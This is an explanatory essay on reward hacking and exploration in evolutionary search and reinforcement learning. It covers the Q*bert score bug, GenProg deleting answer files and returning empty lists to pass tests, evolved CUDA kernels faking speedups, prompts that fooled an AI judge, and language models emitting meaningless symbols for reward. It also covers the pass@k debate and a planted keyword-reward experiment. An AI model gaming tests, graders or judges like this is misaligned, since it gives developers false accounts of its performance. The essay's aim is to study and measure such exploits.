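In the best Q*bert run, the agent completes the first level and then jumps from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out, but the game does not move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that the score counter only goes up to 99,999, so it had to roll over many times. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did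 not know about the bug.

| Method | Average Q*bert score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy, three runs | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 | Chrabaszcz and colleagues |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy, three new runs | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 | Chrabaszcz and colleagues |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy, original result | 148 | Salimans and colleagues |
| A3C (policy gradient) | 13,752 | Salimans and colleagues |
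| A2C (a variant of A3C) | 15,759 | Salimans and colleagues |

The winning network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 test games and scored poorly in the other 22, which explains why its average is so far below a million. The network makes no random choices, so whether it triggered the bug probably depended on the timing of the start. It had apparently learned a route that sets off the bug only from some starting points.

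Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a second strategy, in which the agent scores some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the points for killing it are enough to earn an extra life, so the agent can repeat the trick. Lehman and colleagues instead say that, because of a known bug, the game does not count the jump as a lost life. Evolutionary search is not the only method that finds this kind of shortcut, since policies that Ecoffet and colleagues trained with PPO also learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge.

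In other games, the evolution strategies converged on simple behaviors with low scores. In most Seaquest runs, the agent learned to steer its submarine to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent kept its car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever it hit a rival. Both behaviors are easy to learn and score far more than random play, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe makes them hard to escape. A2C, a policy-gradient method, did even worse on Enduro, scoring 0.

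### Exploits in simulators and tests

The Q*bert bug is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected. Several others involve faults in simulators. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The simulator therefore scored landings that would have destroyed the aircraft as perfectly gentle.

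Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. In one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

Evolution has also exploited tests of computer code. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the test script then gave every candidate a perfect score. Selection could no longer favor one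 candidate over another, just as GRPO has no signal when all 16 answers earn the same reward.

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Feldt's result fits this well. The exploit appeared almost immediately, so it must have been easy to reach by random variation. It had a high base rate in the discovery formula, and a policy-gradient method with similar controls might also have found it quickly.

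### Whether evolution finds more bugs

The anecdotes prove that evolution can find exploits, but they don't show how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what its designers wanted.

Many of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected come from reinforcement learning. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

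Dharna and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely discover similar exploits. In one of their comparisons, an evolutionary algorithm had to find gaits for a six-legged robot that varied in how much of the time they used each foot, including gaits that used no feet at all. For those, the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Years later, an algorithm called PPGA had a similar task with a simulated humanoid, which fell over and slid along on its hips. But PPGA also rewards behaviour for being new, so it is not a clean example of what an ordinary policy gradient would find.

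Q*bert does not provide a controlled comparison either, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not train a policy-gradient agent under the same conditions. The published A3C agent trained on 320 million frames, while the evolution strategy had trained on as many as a billion by its first checkpoint and then continued for several times as long.

The rewards may also have differed. Many reinforcement-learning methods clip rewards, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they noticed that this drew agents to the most valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit every bonus ship that crossed the top of the screen. With clipped rewards, killing the enemy in Q*bert would have earned no more than changing the colour of one cube, so the strategy of dying repeatedly would have been much less attractive.

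There were also too few runs to compare the methods reliably. One success in three gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of roughly 1 to 91 per cent. If a policy-gradient method also found the bug in a third of its runs, three runs would all miss it 30 per cent of the time, and it would take eight runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The other two runs of the simple evolution strategy scored about the same as A3C and A2C, or lower, and three runs of OpenAI's variant did not reach 13,000. The results therefore show a clearer difference between one lucky run and the rest than between evolution and policy gradients.

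How widely an algorithm explores may matter more than which family it belongs to. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained to play NetHack, a dungeon game, using reinforcement learning with extra rewards for whatever a language model judged to be progress. One task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, which no earlier method had managed, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, and then waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that earlier agents missed this trick because they explored less.

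### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made a comparison on the same task in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each generation had only 30 perturbed copies of the model. The copies generated their answers by *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, so all the exploration came from perturbing the parameters.

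In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. If the task was to name a primary colour, "Red" would earn the full reward, but so would any other three characters. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes earned the reward by answering with a few meaningless symbols. This happened with no KL penalty and with a penalty weight of 0.01, but not with weights of 0.0167 or more.

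The evolution strategy never produced such answers, even though it had no KL penalty. Its reward was still comparable to GRPO's, averaging 0.889 and 0.919 in its two settings, compared with 0.867 to 0.911 for GRPO. It also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.27 and 0.81, compared with 0.86 to 1.59. Qiu and colleagues excluded the models that had hacked the reward from these averages.

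They offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO samples every token separately, which gives it many chances to find a single rewarded symbol. The second is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of a neighbourhood of networks, so an exploit that works for one exact set of parameters but fails for nearby ones adds little to that average. Greedy decoding may also help, because a symbol with a probability of one in a thousand appears only if the noise makes it the most likely token, whereas under GRPO it will eventually be sampled and earn a reward.

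The Q*bert bug shows a limit of the neighbourhood argument. A network that tolerates small changes to its parameters can still fail when the game starts slightly differently. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that even their best networks often had this weakness, so selection can keep an exploit that works only some of the time.

The evidence on reward hacking is also limited. It comes from one model and one simple reward, with four runs for each setting. If the evolution strategy hacked the reward in a quarter of its runs, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of seeing no hacking in eight runs. Qiu and colleagues say they still need direct evidence for their explanation of why the two methods differ.

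Their other main experiment suggests that parameter noise can help with the sampling limit. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, solved 0.1 per cent of the problems before training. PPO raised this to 0.3 per cent and GRPO to at most 0.5 per cent, while the evolution strategy reached 14.4 per cent with the same number of evaluated answers. At a success rate of one in a thousand, most of GRPO's groups contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. Perturbing the parameters produces different models, some of which may be better at the task than the original.

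The same method therefore found correct answers that GRPO missed and avoided an exploit that GRPO found. Evolution seems to make different behaviours easy to reach than GRPO does. If it simply searched more widely, we would expect it to have found the exploit too.

### Loopholes in systems that evolve programs

Another kind of evolutionary system evolves what the language model writes and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a language model proposes changes to a program, and an evaluator (code that the user normally supplies) runs the modified program and scores it. The system then gives the model some of the better programs to change further.

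Such a system can keep an exploit after finding it once, because its archive of programs stores an exact copy at the first success. It still has to wait for that first sample, but it avoids the long, slow start of the policy-gradient growth curve. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can then dominate the choice of parents and spread its exploit through the population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read the code of every program that passes, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

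*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, reports that reward hacking is a frequent problem. One user reported that the system had defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A critique agent checked each evaluator for common loopholes before the search began and caught many of them, but new exploits still often emerged during the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the same problem in a safety project that used AlphaEvolve to design monitoring tools.

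Some of these loopholes are very simple. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used a similar system, OpenEvolve, to decide which tokens a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator did not check whether the program stayed within the limit, and the search found a program that did nothing. The search later found another exploit, a program that altered code it was supposed to leave alone. The researchers discarded that program and went back to the best one from almost 200 iterations earlier.

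Evolutionary search can also exploit an AI judge. Dharna and colleagues describe how Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers, and used a second model to judge the answers. Some prompts caused the judge to label safe answers as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. The team switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them, which proved harder to exploit.

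In the most public case, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system evolved kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors, and the company claimed that they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outside analysts could not confirm this. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the check for correct results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one exploit of this type, in which a kernel that does no work can pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory that still contains the right answer.

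Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI (2025) later measured how much such loopholes had mattered. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, they ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard test. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 once they removed the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. In a simple average over 200 tasks, a single fake speedup of 100 times adds about 0.5, so a few can distort the result. The search also helps fakes spread, because it shows the language model up to five earlier kernels from slowest to fastest, and a fake that passes the test would come last, as the best example to follow.

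Lange and colleagues also compared their results with those of Kevin-32B, a model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels. The evolutionary system appeared far better on the full set of tasks, largely because of the loopholes. This is again not a fair test of the two methods, because the evolutionary system used several stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, and any of them might have written the same fake kernels without evolution.

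*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that drawing independent samples from a language model often does as well as evolutionary search while using far fewer tokens. If that also holds for exploits, the model was already likely to write many of the exploits that evolutionary search finds.

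## Reasoning models: does reinforcement learning find what the base model cannot?

If independent samples from a language model often do as well as an evolutionary search, reinforcement learning might also do little more than make answers the model can already produce more likely. Researchers have debated this since 2025, mainly using mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. They compare the *base model*, which is the model before reinforcement learning, with the reasoning model trained from it, giving both many attempts at each problem.

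### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as the discovery formula.

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves each easy problem in 40 per cent of attempts and each hard one in 2 per cent. Training raises the rate on easy problems to 90 per cent and lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.1 per cent.

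| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 21% | 45% |
| Pass@5 | 51% | 50% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training has more than doubled accuracy. But the base model would almost certainly solve any hard problem within 256 attempts, while the trained model would have only a 23 per cent chance.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 7,500 competition problems. On the MATH-500 test set, pass@1 rose from 64.5 to 77.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 96.2 to 93.0 per cent.

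To estimate pass@k, researchers sample N answers to each problem and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If k equals N, one correct answer gives a full score, so a problem with a very low success rate can be scored as solved or unsolved by chance.

### Evidence that training narrows the range of solutions

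The dispute centres on a paper by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, along with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on mathematics. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also overtook the trained models on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images.

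With so many attempts, a model might guess a final answer without solving the problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains little of the base model's lead there. Guessing is even less likely to succeed on coding problems, where a program has to pass many tests.

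They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. For two problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, the trained model's answers resembled those that the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are a small sample, but the base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. Every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

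Some of the improvement at pass@1 reflects answer formatting more than reasoning. The usual checker looks for the final answer in a marked box, and base models often put it somewhere else or format it badly. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

### ProRL and the questions gained and lost

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) use their method, ProRL, to challenge the view that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing answers more common. They argue that models need much longer training than usual, and that gains appear where the base model is weak. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's results on two-dimensional letter puzzles as the main evidence for new abilities.

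ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and trains it further using GRPO, with several changes that keep the policy exploring. These include a looser upper clip and a KL penalty whose reference model is periodically replaced. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the resulting models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question.

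Instead of comparing only averages, they recorded which questions each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only starting model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

ProRL failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved, and solved 48 that it had missed. If training had changed nothing, luck would have produced about as many gains as losses, so the decline in coverage is real. The ratio of losses to gains exaggerates it, though, because the starting model could already solve three-quarters of the questions. ProRL lost 6.8 per cent of the questions that the starting model had solved and gained 5.7 per cent of those that it had missed.

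Results on individual tasks support both sides. On a hard graph-colouring task, one attempt succeeded 12 per cent of the time before training and 96 per cent afterwards, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which is consistent with the ProRL paper's claim. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

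*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two positions. It proposes that early training favours answers that are already likely and can narrow the range of solvable problems, while prolonged training can later widen that range. In some of the runs that Wu and colleagues followed, coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva instead rose at intermediate checkpoints and ended below where it started.

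### How a model can learn while pass@256 falls

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to training on problems the model can already solve. Their training sampled 8 answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would all fail only about once in 10¹⁵ times. Making the correct answer more common can therefore hardly raise pass@256 on that problem, but it can make other solutions rarer and, because problems share the network's parameters, affect other problems too.

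The falling average hid some gains. Of 265 problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, the trained model solved 70 at least once after two passes through the training data. When training ended after 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these gains may have been luck. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.3 per cent has a 46 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 54 per cent chance of being solved in the next 256. Chen and colleagues calculated that going from no correct answers to five or more would be unlikely without a real change. Only 3 of the 38 final gains met this standard, while 32 of the 152 losses met it in reverse. The evidence for losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for lasting gains.

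An experiment supports their explanation more directly. When they updated the model only on problems where all 8 sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. Each update made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had not yet sampled.

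They turned this into a method that gives most weight to groups with no correct answers and ignores groups in which at least half the answers are correct. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3 per cent (16 problems) to 63.3 per cent (19), whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7 per cent (14). The experiments used one model and one training run per method.

### Tasks on which the base model scored zero

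Sun and colleagues built a clearer test around Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colours on their tapes. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in that language during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, a factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

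Plain GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then gave programs partial credit for the share of test cases they passed. After about 100 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles completely. The researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, and little seemed to happen for roughly another 450 steps. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

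Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long plateau. The plain growth curve has the same shape, so the jump may not mark when the model first found the strategy. The starting success rate may also have been above zero. Even with no successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the average rate could be as high as 0.02 per cent.

Still, the partial rewards made a large practical difference, because the same algorithm had failed without them. Training on easier puzzles also worked if they required a similar method. Training on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, while training on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not help. Success stayed at zero on a harder family of puzzles, even with partial rewards.

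New abilities can also come from combining old ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the solution 35 per cent of the time, although it may never have done so before.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining skills they already have. This ability carried over to a second task on which the model had not practised combining skills, as long as it already knew that task's basic skills. In their experiments, ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither effect. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* adds a test with a fully known pretraining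 set, made up of chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After training with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit when it trained models on chains of algebra exercises. If earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two exercises, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each exercise separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately also almost always failed to combine them. The simple multiplication above leaves out the step of noticing that the skills belong together, which a model may hardly ever take by itself.

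Outside help can supply a step missing from the model's own samples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a few solutions from a teacher model before each of three rounds of GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary training. This shows that the original limit is not permanent, but the gain did not come from the model's own samples alone.

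### Entropy collapse

Researchers often measure how much a policy still explores by its *entropy*, which is high when probability is spread over many next tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. The entropy at one token position is −Σ p · ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.06.

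During reinforcement learning, entropy tends to fall quickly towards zero. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 gradient steps, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, the first 200 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in accuracy.

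They fitted accuracy R to entropy H with the formula

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy would be 34 per cent at an entropy of 0.6, 43 per cent at 0.3, and at most 50 per cent. Using only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the final accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

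The reason for the fall follows from the policy gradient. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each action, the change in entropy after a small step is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π, π · A )

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when likely actions have high advantages, because training then concentrates still more probability on them. If a rare action has a high advantage, entropy rises. In the experiments, the covariance stayed positive, so entropy kept falling.

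The formula describes a particular kind of run, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and off-policy data have shown different patterns. They attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

### Keeping language models exploring

The traditional remedy is to add the entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the objective. Cui and colleagues found the coefficient hard to tune. Values of 0.001 or less had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with the other settings.

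*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a bonus to the advantage of tokens where the model was uncertain, meaning those with high entropy. Words that often begin a new step of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to be among them. The method caps the bonus so that it does not reverse the original update. It also treats the bonus as a constant when calculating the gradient, so it strengthens uncertain steps in successful answers without directly training the model to be uncertain.

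Neither method keeps a record of which solutions the model has already tried, as the novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge did for screens. A model's wording can vary between attempts while its plan stays the same. Wu and colleagues observed something similar in some trained models, where average uncertainty per token rose while the final answers became less varied.

Cui and colleagues chose to restrain the few tokens that contribute most to the collapse. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a few randomly selected high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the highest-covariance tokens. With KL-Cov, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to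 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. Better accuracy does not by itself mean that these models could solve a wider range of problems.

Entropy is also an incomplete measure of exploration. Yue and colleagues raised the entropy of a trained model's output to match the base model's, but the trained model still trailed the base model at large k. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports changes in entropy that contradict a standard prediction and depend on clipping. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes runs in which low entropy accompanied useful improvement and another in which high entropy came with erratic accuracy. In a further run, Clip-Cov delayed a collapse but did not prevent it.

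### What a very large k can prove

One verified solution proves that the base model can produce it, but no number of failures can show that its true success rate is zero. If 256 attempts all fail, the rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and after 16,384 straight failures it could be as high as 0.018 per cent.

The sampling settings matter too. Yue and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0, which samples from the model's own probabilities. They tested at 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. A solution that depends on an unlikely token could therefore appear in training but be impossible to sample in the test.

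At the other extreme, pass@k becomes meaningless if k is large enough. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They chose limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts because that many are practical to run. The useful comparison is therefore how many attempts a solution takes before and after training. By that measure, going from 12 to 96 per cent on graph colouring is a large gain, even if the base model could already solve the task.

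The 2025 papers tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters and particular training methods, so their results do not establish a limit for current systems. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, using training and search that these papers did not test. Those proofs do not settle whether reinforcement learning finds solutions that the base model cannot, because a system that can check its own attempts can find a correct proof even when its attempts very rarely succeed.

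### The same limit for exploits

Pass@k can count answers that the designers did not want, including exploits. Where training mainly sharpens what the base model already does, it will make existing exploits common and seldom create new ones. It can also make a rare exploit disappear, just as it removed some rare correct solutions. Where partial credit or combined skills lead to solutions that the base model never produced, they can also lead to new exploits.

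Exploits often have an advantage over honest solutions because the same trick works on many problems. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the model wrote 160 answers to each problem during training. A correct solution that works on only one problem, and has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in any given answer, would have only a 15 per cent chance of appearing during the run. An equally rare trick that fooled the grader on every problem would appear about eight times in each step of 8,192 answers.

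This also limits what developers can learn by testing a model before training. If 256 sampled answers contain no exploit, the true rate could still be above 1 per cent, and a large training step could contain dozens of exploits.

A fall in entropy would be a late warning that an exploit is spreading. In the model with two behaviours, entropy rises until the exploit appears in half of all rollouts, and falls after that. Methods that keep entropy high may help a policy find better honest solutions, but they also keep rare exploits likely enough to be sampled.

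## A planted keyword reward: how rarity delays an exploit

Researchers seldom know an exploit's base rate, the share of rollouts that show it before reinforcement learning begins, because they usually notice the exploit only after it has spread. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) avoids this problem by planting an exploit. A language model writes short texts, and part of its reward secretly depends on whether a text contains a particular word. Searching the texts for that word shows how common the exploit is at every step.

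The model was Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. In Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, a manual for its training service, batch size means the number of rollouts, so one run sampled 12,800 texts. The reward was

(1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

Here "visible" is the score on the task in the prompt, "hidden" is 1 if the text contains the secret word and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the hidden part. Prime Intellect does not report w, although it affects how fast the word spreads. By default, Prime Intellect's software subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so doubling w makes training reinforce the word about twice as strongly.

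A secret word is a harmless and easy exploit. It takes a single choice and works on every prompt, whereas cheating on a coding task may take several correct steps. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells reinforcement learning on its own hardware and used the same post to launch a programme of free credits for outside experiments. It says a run costs $0.64 and takes 30 minutes.

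### Base rate and time to one half

Prime Intellect compared rare and common words by asking the model for a story about an ancient forest, with no further rules, and training it separately on each word.

| Secret word | Texts with the word before training | Steps until half the texts had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
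| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The exploit took longer to learn when the word was rarer. Prime Intellect reports that each doubling of the base rate above 1 per cent meant three to five fewer steps, and that the relationship was flatter below 1 per cent. The figure for rates above 1 per cent is based on only two words, Forgotten and Midnight, because Whisper was already in most of the texts. The claim about lower rates is hard to reconcile with the table. Each halving of the base rate adds about 15 steps between Midnight and Ocean, and more than 55 between Copper and Tuesday. The relationship is flat only between Ocean and Copper.

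The measured delays lie between the predictions of the two growth equations. When both are scaled to match Midnight's 18 steps, the natural gradient equation predicts 23 steps for Ocean and 28 for Tuesday, while the plain gradient equation predicts 56 and 165.

However, the base rates of the rarest words are very uncertain. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 texts and found Tuesday in one, Copper in two and Ocean in three. Finding a word in one text out of 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004 to 0.87 per cent, so the order of the three rarest words could be wrong.

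The words also differ in how well they suit a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, as in "copper key", and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote, making "iron" more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect chose words that varied in how closely they related to the topic, so the rare words also tended to fit less naturally, and the poor fit may explain some of the delay for "Tuesday".

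Prime Intellect reports no repeats of these runs. Chance matters most for a rare word, since one run may sample it several times early on and another may not. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found in 325 coding runs that the starting rate alone does not determine the onset, and that repeats of the same training recipe differ.

### Three phases and a peak in variance

In the other experiments, the secret word was "silver" and the prompts set rules that a program could check. Prime Intellect describes three phases. At first, hardly any texts contain the word. The share of texts containing it then climbs to about one half in roughly 20 steps. After that, the share stays above one half, and soon nearly every text contains the word.

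The variance of the hidden reward within a group follows the same pattern. If a share q of the texts contains the word, the variance is q(1 − q), which is about 0.01 when q is 1 per cent, 0.25 when q is 50 per cent, and about 0.01 again when q is 99 per cent.

The push towards the word rises and falls with this variance. The hidden part of the reward gives each text with the word an advantage of w(1 − q) and each text without it an advantage of −wq. When the word is rare, almost every text has a hidden advantage close to zero. When half the texts contain it, every text gets either +w/2 or −w/2, so the whole batch pushes towards the word. When nearly all the texts contain it, almost every hidden advantage is close to zero again.

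Prime Intellect found that in every run where the word took over, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when 34 to 58 per cent of the texts contained the word. This timing is mostly arithmetic, because the company defines takeoff as the step at which the word's share passes one half for good, and q(1 − q) is highest at one half. The peak therefore comes too late to serve as a warning. The earlier rise could serve as one, since the variance has already reached 0.09 when a tenth of the texts contain the word. But it would only help someone who knows which part of the reward to watch.

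### Easy, hard and improvable tasks

Prime Intellect then varied the visible task. One prompt asked for a short text on the benefits of exercise and listed nine rules, such as no commas, all lower case and exactly five sentences. The company changed how many rules counted and how their results combined into a score.

| Visible score | What it did in training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
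|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule or get nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest rule only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word took over sooner when the visible task was already solved or out of reach (38 to 51 steps) than when the model could still improve at it (58 to 77 steps). This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because a random ordering of the five runs would put the two improvable tasks last one time in ten. Those two runs are also further from each other (19 steps) than from the nearest of the other three (7 steps).

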